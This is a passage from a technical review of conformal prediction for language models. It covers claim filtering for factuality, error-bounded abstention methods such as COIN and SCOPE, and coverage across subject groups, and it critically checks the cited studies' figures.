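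The guarantee applies to the whole text, not to each claim. At a target of 80%, one filtered answer in five can still contain a false claim, and the user does not know which answers are affected. The requirement is still demanding for long answers. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being true, a text with ten claims would be free of errors only 82% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only a fixed share of the remaining claims to be true, but found that this gained little.

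Merging can also cause problems, since the guarantee assumes that the final text contains exactly the claims that passed the filter. In one published example, about an Indian high jumper, the filter removed the claim that he had polio, but the merged text still says he pursued his passion "despite his condition", although it hasn't mentioned a condition.

### The first results, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write, split, score and merge the answers. Their best practical scoring method compares each claim with five further answers to the same prompt. It adds a point for each answer that supports the claim, subtracts a point for each that contradicts it, and adds nothing for an answer that does not mention it.

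The evaluation used 50 answers from each of three datasets, with the claims labelled by hand using Google to check facts. FActScore contains requests for biographies, MATH contains competition problems, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into a search engine. Only about 25% of the biographies were free of false claims before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the other two datasets, about 75% of answers were free of false claims before filtering. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points and removed roughly a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

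The average over 1,000 random splits was very close to the target. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 points, partly because each split had only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing.

The filter shortened most biographies without removing every claim. In a mathematics problem with three powers to evaluate, it removed the one that GPT-4 had got wrong and left a partial solution for the user to finish. But it removed all the claims from one biography of a Colombian athlete, and the system instead recommended using a search engine, which counts as a success under the guarantee.

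### Filtering answers that come with a reference text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filtering on a larger scale in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* and examined how useful the remaining text is. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The study skips the search and supplies a text that contains the answer or allows the model to work it out, so its results exclude the errors that a real search would add.

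| Dataset | Task | Size | Reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Write a paragraph about a person's life | 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH | Solve a competition problem | 12,446 problems, of which most tests use 1,050 | Background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano |
| Natural Questions | Answer a search query | 10,000 queries, of which most tests use 1,000 | A long answer from the dataset |

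The 13 open models are from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families and range from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Depending on the experiment, some write answers and some score claims. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, splits the answers into claims, labels the claims and merges those left after filtering. It also writes the answers in most comparisons of scoring methods.

GPT-5 nano labels a claim true only if the reference supports it, so a correct fact that is missing from the Wikipedia page counts as false. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels matched those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students' labels matched each other 73.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model as a judge, but the figures also show that "true" is loosely defined here. The guarantee applies to the judge's labels, so a person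 might reject some of the claims in an answer that the judge labels entirely factual.

The study compares two families of scoring methods:

- For model confidence, a language model reads the claim and usually the reference too, and states how likely the claim is to be true.
- For entailment, a much smaller model estimates whether the reference supports the claim. One version, with 184 million parameters, reads the whole reference at once. Two others compare the claim with each sentence separately. One of these averages the results, ignoring neutral sentences, and the other lets a single contradiction overrule any support.

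### Why an empty answer counts as factual

The standard measure, empirical factuality, is the share of filtered answers in which every remaining claim is true. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. The proof of the guarantee depends on this convention, because every answer must have some threshold that makes it factual, even if that threshold removes every claim.

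A few confident mistakes in the calibration data are enough to make the filter remove every claim from every new answer. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the filter uses the 18th smallest of the answers' individual thresholds. If two of the 19 answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the filter's threshold equals that score, and no claim in a new answer can exceed it. Factuality would then be 100%, but users would receive only empty answers.

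Chen and colleagues therefore report the non-empty rate, the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and non-vacuous factuality, which leaves out the empty answers:

non-vacuous factuality = (empirical factuality − share of empty answers) ÷ non-empty rate

Suppose 90% of filtered answers count as factual, including the 30% that are empty. Of every 100 answers, 70 are non-empty, and 60 of those 70, or 86%, are free of false claims. If half of the answers were empty, the figure would be 40 out of 50, or 80%. A user who reads only the non-empty answers therefore gets a lower rate of factual answers than the 90% the method guarantees.

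Another measure, power, is the average share of true claims that survive the filter. A text can still keep many true claims and lose the one that the user needed. Sufficient correctness is the share of filtered answers with enough correct information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-5 nano. A filter cannot supply information that the original answer lacked, so the conditional form compares the answers before and after filtering:

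conditional sufficient correctness = (filtered answers that are sufficient) ÷ (original answers that were sufficient)

If 80 of 100 original answers were sufficient and 48 still are after filtering, sufficient correctness is 48% and the conditional form is 60%. The conditional form is never lower, because its denominator is at most the total number of answers. The definition therefore guarantees the result Chen and colleagues report, that the conditional form consistently matched or exceeded sufficient correctness. The difference between the two measures depends on the share of original answers that were insufficient, which was higher on MATH and Natural Questions than on FActScore.

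### How much survives, and which scores help

At high targets on FActScore, filtering kept few true claims with any of the scoring methods and left many answers empty. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) filtered texts on eight kinds of subject, from biographies to landmarks, with a target of only 80%. A single threshold removed about 82% of the true claims in texts by Mistral 7B and 81% in those by Gemma 3 12B, leaving an average of 3.7 and 4.6 claims per text. In the earlier biography test, filtering at the same target kept around half of GPT-4's claims, so that result does not hold for weaker models and other scoring methods.

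References improved the original answers in every model family that Chen and colleagues tested. For less well-known people, Qwen3-4B with a Wikipedia page gave sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Giving the reference to the scoring model as well let more true claims through the filter. Asking the scoring model for a number instead of a true-or-false verdict also helped fairly consistently, as did averaging five responses. Asking it to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not reliably help.

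Larger scoring models were not reliably better either. Performance improved with size in the Llama family but not in Qwen3 or SmolLM2. At a target of 95%, filtering with Qwen3-0.6B left sufficient answers as often as filtering with Qwen3-32B on all three datasets. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model did not consistently beat the 20-billion-parameter one. This is likely because scoring with access to the reference depends more on comparing two texts than on factual knowledge.

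The small entailment model that reads the whole reference matched or beat model confidence on FActScore. The labels favour the entailment model because GPT-5 nano also judges claims by whether the reference supports them. On MATH, model confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Mathematical steps often follow from the background knowledge only after further reasoning, which an entailment model may be unable to do.

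Chen and colleagues estimate that 2,000 tokens take 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations with the entailment model and 1.44 × 10¹³ with gpt-oss-20b, about 29 times as many. The ratio is about 67 for Qwen3-8B and exceeds 100 only for DeepSeek-R1, which is not one of the study's 13 models. These estimates do not support their statement that the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b. The reduction in computation is still large, and averaging five responses per claim would increase it.

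### When the calibration answers differ from the new ones

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without exchangeability by setting the threshold with the 50 labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto and applying it to answers from smaller open models. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 answers from the same model that produced the test answers. With the GPT-4 data, factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large on MATH.

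With some entailment scores, factuality seemed to hold up when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but filtering kept few true claims. With Llama 3.2 3B, factuality fell for these scores too. Chen and colleagues conclude that users should collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy. However, the test changed more than the model. GPT-4 had answered without reference texts, and people had labelled its claims with the help of Google, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled the new claims against a reference. Any of these differences could have shifted the threshold.

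A separate test keeps the calibration data unchanged and inserts false claims into the test answers. GPT-5 nano rewrites 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer as plausible falsehoods. It then checks whether each one looks like a mistake it might have made itself, and rewrites any that don't. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. On MATH, where changing a single number can make a step false, it fell rapidly even at 10%. Very high factuality targets restored some factuality but removed most of the true claims.

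Part of the drop occurs because a filter must remove every inserted falsehood to leave an answer free of them. If it catches each one independently with a probability of 90%, it removes all the falsehoods from 90% of answers that contain one, but from only 59% (0.9⁵) of answers that contain five. GPT-5 nano selected the falsehoods for being convincing, so the test is closer to a deliberate attack than to the ordinary errors of a new model.

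Chen and colleagues also tried inserting false claims into the calibration data, so that the threshold would account for them. With 25% false claims in the test answers, factuality stayed below the target when the calibration answers had only 10% false claims, and returned to it when they had 25%. But the stricter threshold left many more answers empty, particularly on MATH. A user would also have to know the share of false claims in advance. Better calibration can restore the target factuality, but distinguishing the inserted claims from the true ones requires a better score.

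### Keeping more text by promising less

The most direct way to keep more claims is to improve the score. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) combine four scores and learn how much weight to give each. Their method, conditional boosting, calculates how the conformal threshold changes when the weights change slightly, then adjusts the weights step by step so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a target of 90%, boosting raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

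Their other method lets the promised probability vary by question. It chooses a level that should preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the user. In one example, about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed target of 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while a level of 63% preserved almost all of it. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

A varying level is useful only if it is accurate. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee that, within chosen groups of questions and ranges of levels,

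share of answers with no false claim = average level reported for those answers

Among answers with a reported level between 70% and 75%, for example, between 70% and 75% of them should contain no false claims. Tests with 2,354 calibration answers and 500 test answers, repeated over 100 random splits, agreed with this. The method also kept at least 70% of the claims in most cases, as intended. But it does not make the text more reliable. A patient who reads the vaccine answer has a 37% chance of reading at least one false claim, and the level does not show which claim might be false.

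### A different threshold for each prompt

Ordinary filtering also uses the same threshold for easy and hard subjects. Cherian and colleagues found that, after this filtering, biographies of people who probably appear less in the training data were correct substantially less often than other biographies. To guarantee a success rate for each group, someone has to define the groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting a suitable threshold from the prompt.

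Their method turns each prompt into a vector of 32 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network, trained on one part of the labelled data, uses this vector to predict how uncertain a claim can be before it is likely to be false. The method divides every uncertainty score by that prediction and uses another part of the data to calibrate a common threshold for the divided scores. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 for a prompt about a landmark and 0.4 for one about an invention, and the common threshold is 0.9. The filter keeps landmark claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.18 and invention claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.36. The overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because the network was not trained on the calibration data.

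The experiments used 300 texts in each of eight categories, with labels from GPT-4o. Claim-conditioned probability, which had done best on claims in LM-Polygraph, was again the best of six uncertainty scores. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B with a target of 80%. Factuality is the share of filtered texts with no false claim, and the last two columns are averages over all eight categories.

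| Method | Needs category labels | Factuality, artworks | Factuality, movies | Distance from target, in points | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 65.1% | 87.7% | 6.45 | 83% |
| Prompt-dependent threshold | No | 81.2% | 80.0% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Boosting (Cherian and colleagues) | Yes | 81.8% | 81.2% | 2.12 | 89% |
| One threshold per category | Yes | 80.0% | 80.2% | 0.50 | 82% |

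With a single threshold, more than a third of the filtered texts about artworks contained a false claim, although the average over all categories was close to the target. Prompt-dependent thresholds corrected nearly all of this without using category labels. For Mistral 7B, the average distance from the target fell from 3.60 to 0.87 points. But results for individual categories varied more between random splits, because training the network used part of the data.

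The method distributes the filtering differently but removes almost as many claims as a single threshold. For Gemma, it kept 4.82 claims per text, compared with 4.64 for a single threshold, and removed about 81% of the true claims. Boosting removed more claims than a single threshold did, so its advantage on medical questions did not carry over. This was partly because boosting was stricter than necessary, with an average factuality of about 82%.

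### One prompt format for seven selection tasks

Other researchers try to improve the scores without writing a new prompt for every task. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a model labelled examples of what to keep instead of a description. They select the examples two at a time, in four ways, and average the four scores.

Their guarantee is that the selected text contains at least a chosen share of the relevant sentences, whereas the conformal factuality guarantee concerns whether everything in the text is true. Returning the whole document trivially satisfies the first, and returning nothing trivially satisfies the second. The seven datasets cover tasks such as summarising financial documents, finding evidence in medical papers and detecting personal information, but none involves removing false claims.

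With 100 calibration examples per dataset, the share of documents that met the requirement stayed within one percentage point of the target on average. The combined score ranked relevant sentences better than a detailed handwritten prompt on all seven datasets. Average precision, which is 1 when every relevant sentence ranks above every irrelevant one, rose from 0.350 to 0.516 on the financial summaries and from 0.718 to 0.828 on contract clauses. The better ranking let the system discard more irrelevant text at the same target. In the best case, it kept about half as much text as it did with the handwritten prompt.

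Averaging helps when the scores make errors on different sentences. Suppose two sentences are relevant, and one score gives them 0.2 and 0.8 while another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With either score alone, the threshold must be as low as 0.2 to keep both sentences, but their averages are both 0.5, so a stricter threshold of 0.5 keeps them. Huang and colleagues found that averaging four runs of the handwritten prompt did not produce the same gain on six of the seven datasets, which suggests that the variety of examples matters more than the extra computation.

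The same reasoning could apply to false claims. In that case the threshold depends on the false claim with the highest confidence score, and averaging would lower that score if the other scoring methods gave the claim low scores. The falsehoods in the tests by Chen and colleagues would be hard to filter this way, because a model had chosen them for being convincing and several methods might give the same falsehood a high score.

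## Answering only when the error rate can be kept below a limit

Prediction sets and claim filtering both change the form of the answer. Many systems instead have to give one answer or none, and their operators want a limit on the share of answers that are wrong. A threshold chosen from a risk-coverage curve does not guarantee such a limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's early method for deep networks chose a threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit with high probability, and several methods from 2026 try to do the same for language models.

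### Choosing a threshold with a safety margin

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The user has the model answer a calibration set, computes an uncertainty score for each answer and marks the answer right or wrong. For each possible threshold, the user counts the answers that score at or below it, which are the accepted answers, and the errors among them. The user then uses these two counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among accepted answers. The true rate has only a small probability δ, such as 5%, of exceeding this bound. Finally, the user picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while the bound stays within the error limit α.

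The exact version is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For w errors among m accepted answers,

upper bound = the largest error rate R at which the chance of w or fewer errors in m answers is still at least δ

In the simplest case, none of the answers accepted at a threshold is wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no error in m answers would be 0.95 to the power m, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. A user therefore needs 59 accepted answers without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of such answers are wrong. With one error the user needs 93 accepted answers, and with two, 124.

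The Hoeffding bound, w/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), is simpler but never tighter than the exact bound, and it is often much looser. It requires 600 accepted answers without an error to support the same claim. The table applies both bounds to an invented set of 400 calibration answers, with δ = 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
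| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.3 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| 0.4 | 350 | 14 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 10.5% |

With an error limit of 5%, the user would choose a threshold of 0.3. The observed error at 0.4 is also below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. With the Hoeffding bound, no threshold qualifies, so the system would not answer any questions.

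Each bound holds for a single threshold fixed in advance. As with Conformal Language Modeling, testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, which for 100 thresholds raises the requirement from 59 error-free answers to 149. In their experiments, however, the program checks every threshold at the full δ and keeps the largest that passes, so the proof does not cover the results they report. The proof also assumes independent examples, not just exchangeable ones.

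### Errors per question and errors per answer

"At most 10% errors" can mean two different things. The joint error is the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. The conditional error, which is the same as selective risk, is the chance that an answer is wrong once the system has given it:

joint error = answer coverage × conditional error

A system that answers 20% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong has a conditional error of 40% and a joint error, measured over all questions, of 8%. It meets a joint limit of 10%, although users should put little trust in the answers it gives.

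According to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, the conformal abstention method that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2024 limits the joint error. It uses conformal risk control, a version of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. The joint error suits this method because accepting more answers can only add errors to the total. The conditional error can rise or fall, as it did in the ten-answer example at the start. For a joint limit, it is enough that

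(errors among accepted calibration answers + 1) ÷ (all calibration questions + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 8%, the system may make up to 15 errors, whether it gives 40 answers or 190. Fifteen errors in 40 answers would be a conditional error of 37.5%.

Xu and colleagues argue that the conditional error is more useful because anyone can see whether the system has answered. That is true for someone reading an answer, but an operator who wants to limit the number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions may prefer a joint limit. When coverage is low, a joint limit is a poor substitute for a conditional one. A published "error" or "risk" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was divided by the number of questions answered or the number asked.

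### COIN and its successor on the same questions

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence-bound method on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They also tested it on five vision-language models using MMVet, a set of questions about images. They set δ to 5%, used half of each dataset for calibration and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

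The average observed error stayed within the limit on both text datasets. For Qwen2.5-14B with a limit of 15%, the average error was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. With a tenth of the data for calibration, it fell to 13.1% and 10.2%, because fewer examples require a larger safety margin. On CommonsenseQA, the error stopped rising at 16.5% as the limit increased, because the system was by then answering every question.

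Wang and colleagues compared COIN mainly with conformal alignment, which trains a predictor of whether an answer is right and compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. They measured the share of the model's correct answers that each method kept. With the error rate limited to 15%, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment.

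Much of this advantage may come from the scoring. The study counts the share of answers kept as zero in any split where the observed test error is above the limit. Conformal alignment limits the error only on average, so it can exceed the limit in many splits and still work as intended. Another result suggests that this scoring rule has a large effect. For Vicuna-13B with a limit of 25%, the Hoeffding version of COIN scored 0.92 and the Clopper–Pearson version 0.79. With the same data, the looser Hoeffding bound can never accept more answers than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so its higher score must come from having fewer splits set to zero.

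Dong and Shinnou used nearly the same procedure on the same two text datasets, with seven models from 2023 and 2024. They measured uncertainty as semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. They compared the two bounds only with each other. The table gives their results for the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over the splits in which at least one threshold qualified.

| Dataset | Model | Error if it answers everything | Observed error, 5% limit | Share answered, 5% limit | Splits with no threshold, 5% limit | Observed error, 10% limit | Share answered, 10% limit |
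|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 of 100 | 9.2% | 87% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 of 100 | 9.0% | 61% |
| CommonsenseQA | Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 of 100 | 7.1% | 13% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 of 100 | 8.8% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 of 100 | 9.0% | 94% |
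| TriviaQA | Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 of 100 | 8.6% | 57% |

Models answer fewer questions under a stricter limit. On CommonsenseQA, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% reduces the number of questions Llama 3.1 8B answers by more than a third. The choice of bound also matters more at strict limits. With a 5% limit on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding bound never yielded a threshold for six of the seven models.

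For the two Vicuna models, the observed error is above 5% in the few splits that returned a threshold. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often a bad threshold appears among all splits, including those that return none. When few splits return a threshold, those thresholds are more likely to have qualified by luck. A threshold found only after several attempts with new calibration data is therefore suspect.

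COIN uses "power" to mean the share of correct answers kept, while Dong and Shinnou use it to mean the share of all answers kept. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA with an error limit of 15%, Dong and Shinnou's system answered 95.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.1%. That works out to keeping about 99% of the model's correct answers, compared with 85% for COIN. The studies used different uncertainty scores, but the rule that sets some of COIN's splits to zero probably explains part of the gap.

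The limit also applies only to answers the benchmark marks as wrong. Qwen2.5-14B's overall error rate on CommonsenseQA, where grading is simple, was similar in the two studies (16.5% and 16.8%). On TriviaQA, it was 8.8% for Dong and Shinnou and at least 19% for Wang and colleagues. Both teams accepted an answer if a model rated it similar enough to the reference, but Dong and Shinnou set the cut-off at 0.6 and Wang and colleagues at 0.7. The lower cut-off probably explains some of the difference. With it, the model could answer almost every question and stay within a 10% limit.

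### Fixing the share of questions answered

Xu and colleagues instead let the user choose how many questions the system should answer, and they estimate how many of the answers will be right. They set the threshold by applying ordinary split conformal prediction to the uncertainty scores of all calibration answers. With 199 calibration questions and a target of answering at least half, the threshold is the 100th smallest score.

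Suppose the model got 120 of the 199 questions right, and 80 of those answers are among the 100 accepted. The method computes

lower bound on accuracy = (share of right answers it keeps) × (accuracy on the calibration questions) ÷ (highest expected share answered)

This gives (80/121) × (120/199) ÷ (0.5 + 1/200), or about 79%, just below the observed 80%. Xu and colleagues call the result a guarantee, but the derivation treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy, so it allows for almost no sampling error. With 80 right answers out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound of only about 72% at 95% confidence.

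Like the path probe of Eusebi and colleagues, their uncertainty score tracks how each layer's multilayer perceptron updates the model's internal vector. It measures how much these updates contribute to the vector, how far the vector turns, and how closely the vector points in the direction typical of questions the model answers correctly. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

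The study tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets: Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, a set of simple questions based on Wikidata, the science set SciQ, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The target share of questions answered ranged from 10% to 90%. The new score gave the highest average accuracy on answered questions, 75.0%, so about one answer in four was wrong. The study did not set a limit on the error rate.

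The eight baselines included perplexity, semantic entropy, SAR and P(True). For Gemma 3 4B, the new score's AUROC was 0.86 on TruthfulQA, against 0.70 for the best baseline, but on CommonsenseQA it was only 0.72, against 0.71. The new score had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers from each dataset. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of most of the baselines and found that this often made them worse. However, a classifier can learn little from a single-number baseline. A comparison with another probe of the model's activations, trained on the same labels, would better test the value of the geometric measurements.

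### Accepting only some of a judge's decisions

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate of these decisions by having the judge abstain when its uncertainty is too high. An error is a decision that differs from the human preference in the dataset.

Judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so SCOPE shows each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities the judge gives each response. If the judge gives a response 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the two responses' averaged probabilities (0.65 and 0.35), which is also 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the judge gave the response 0.95 in both orders, the score would be 0.20.

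To set the threshold, SCOPE requires

(errors among accepted calibration decisions + 1) ÷ (accepted calibration decisions) ≤ α

This is much less strict than a confidence bound. With a limit of 10% and 500 accepted decisions, it allows 49 errors, while the Clopper–Pearson method with 95% confidence allows 38. The stated guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only the average over calibration sets.

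The main experiments used 2,000 pairs, without ties, from each of three collections of human preferences. The judges were three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows results for the smallest and largest judges at an error limit of 10%, averaged over 1,000 random splits. The "plain threshold" baseline accepts as many decisions as it can while keeping the uncorrected error rate on the calibration data within the limit.

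| Dataset | Judge | Error without abstaining | Plain threshold: share accepted, error | SCOPE: share accepted, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 10.2%, 11.6% | 24.6%, 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 39.6%, 10.2% | 54.3%, 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.3% | 43.0%, 10.1% | 59.4%, 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4% | 87.2%, 10.1% | 93.5%, 9.9% |
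| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.9% | 29.7%, 10.3% | 43.0%, 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 56.5%, 10.1% | 58.3%, 9.9% |

SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, while the plain threshold's was above 10% in every one, sometimes only slightly. Another baseline accepted any decision with a stated probability of at least 90%. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, it accepted 91% of the decisions, and 25% of those were wrong.

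SCOPE also accepted more decisions than the plain threshold in 10 of the 12 combinations. The gain must come from querying the judge in both orders, since the plain threshold used the judge's probability from a single order and SCOPE's correction only makes the rule stricter. At a limit of 5%, even SCOPE accepted only 1.8% of decisions on MT-Bench for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Badshah and colleagues' guarantee does not hold for every uncertainty score, although they present it as if it does. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time, the score is random noise, and the error limit is 10%. Ten accepted calibration decisions without an error are then enough to set a threshold. The ten decisions with the lowest scores are all correct with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the rule sets a threshold at least that often, and 20% of the decisions it then accepts will be wrong.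 The scores in the experiments were far better than noise, and the observed errors suggest that the problem was small there. For a new judge with a weak score, a confidence bound would be safer.

### When confident errors set a floor

Choosing the threshold better cannot help if the model's most confident answers contain too many errors. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this problem with entropy-based scores. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical question sets, BioASQ and MedicalQA.

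Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong answer to a TriviaQA question ten times, so many of its errors had the same score as its most reliable answers. A threshold can't separate answers with equal scores, so if 50 answers have zero entropy and ten of them are wrong, the system must either accept all 50, with an error rate of 20%, or accept none. This may also be why Dong and Shinnou, in their test on TriviaQA, found a threshold for Vicuna 7B at the 5% limit in only one of 100 splits, although the model could answer more than half of the questions at the 10% limit.

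AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while performance under a strict limit depends only on the most confident answers. The table compares two invented scores for the same 100 answers, 60 of which are right.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident group | 40 right and 10 wrong, tied | 40 right |
| Next group | 20 right | 20 right and 40 wrong, tied |
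| Least confident group | 30 wrong | none |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Share answered with at most 5% observed errors | 0% | 40% |
| Share answered with at most 15% observed errors | 70% | 40% |

Both scores have the same AUROC, but only B is of any use at 5%, and A is much better at 15%.

Phillips and colleagues therefore measure how closely a system meets the limits it aims for. They choose each threshold by the observed calibration error, without a confidence bound, and compute

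target calibration error = average of |test error − limit| over limits from 5% to 30%

The proposed remedy adds a probe, a logistic regression that uses the model's activations just before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be right. A second logistic regression combines the probe with the entropy score. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the probe had the same AUROC (0.752) and similar excess AURC (0.170 and 0.161). But the target calibration error was 0.215 for semantic entropy, 0.074 for the probe and 0.057 for the combination.

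However, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the target calibration error in only five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in the other seven. For Qwen3 4B on BioASQ, the error rose from 0.197 to 0.389. The probe helped more often with two scores that take less computation, the average token log-probability and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. With each of these, the error fell in eight of the 12 combinations. The estimates are also noisy because each test set had only about 150 questions. Gemma's figure of 0.215, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.149.

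Target calibration error also has a flaw that affects these comparisons. When a threshold accepts no answers, the measure uses the model's error rate on all questions instead. A system that correctly refuses to answer at a 5% limit therefore gets the same result as one that answers everything. A high value can mean that the system made too many errors or that it answered no questions, and an operator would regard these differently.

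## Conformal coverage under changed conditions and within subject groups

The conformal guarantee holds only on average, so coverage on a benchmark can be 90% overall even when it is far lower in some subjects. That figure may also not hold in practice, because most benchmarks draw calibration and test questions from the same pool and run the model identically on both. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems. Larger prediction sets always raise coverage, so a fix is more useful if it restores coverage without making the sets much larger.

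### Medical exams in Arabic and English

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* tests two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B (a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic), on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions. Each of the 24 settings combines a model, a language, a coverage target of 80%, 90% or 95%, and either raw or temperature-scaled probabilities. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting.

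Coverage was less even within subjects. For Qwen with scaled probabilities and a 90% target, it ranged from 81% to 96% across English subjects with at least 30 questions, and from 78% to 96% across Arabic subjects. The lowest figures were for microbiology in English (74 questions) and surgery in Arabic (128 questions). Mariya calls this analysis exploratory, and chance may explain some of the spread. If true coverage were 90%, a figure based on 74 questions would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points, so the low figure for microbiology may be due to chance, given how many subjects were compared. The shortfall in surgery is over four times the typical error for 128 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

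Many of the sets also contained every option and so gave the user no information. The table shows results with scaled probabilities and a 90% target. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the coverage of the sets that left out at least one option.

| Model and language | Coverage | Average share of options in a set | Sets with every option | Coverage of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
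| Qwen, English | 90.5% | 63% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 90.1% | 78% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 90.2% | 86% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 90.0% | 89% | 67% | 70% |

When Jais's prediction sets left out at least one option on the Arabic exam, they left out the right answer 30% of the time. Two thirds of its sets included every option, which brought average coverage up to 90%. The two exams differ in subjects and difficulty, so the gap between them may not be due to language.

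### A separate threshold for each group

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, applies the usual procedure separately within each group, so each group has its own threshold. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions in its group, coverage is at least 1 − α in every group. Hard subjects get looser thresholds and larger sets, and easy subjects get the reverse, so the method restores coverage where it was too low without necessarily making the average set larger.

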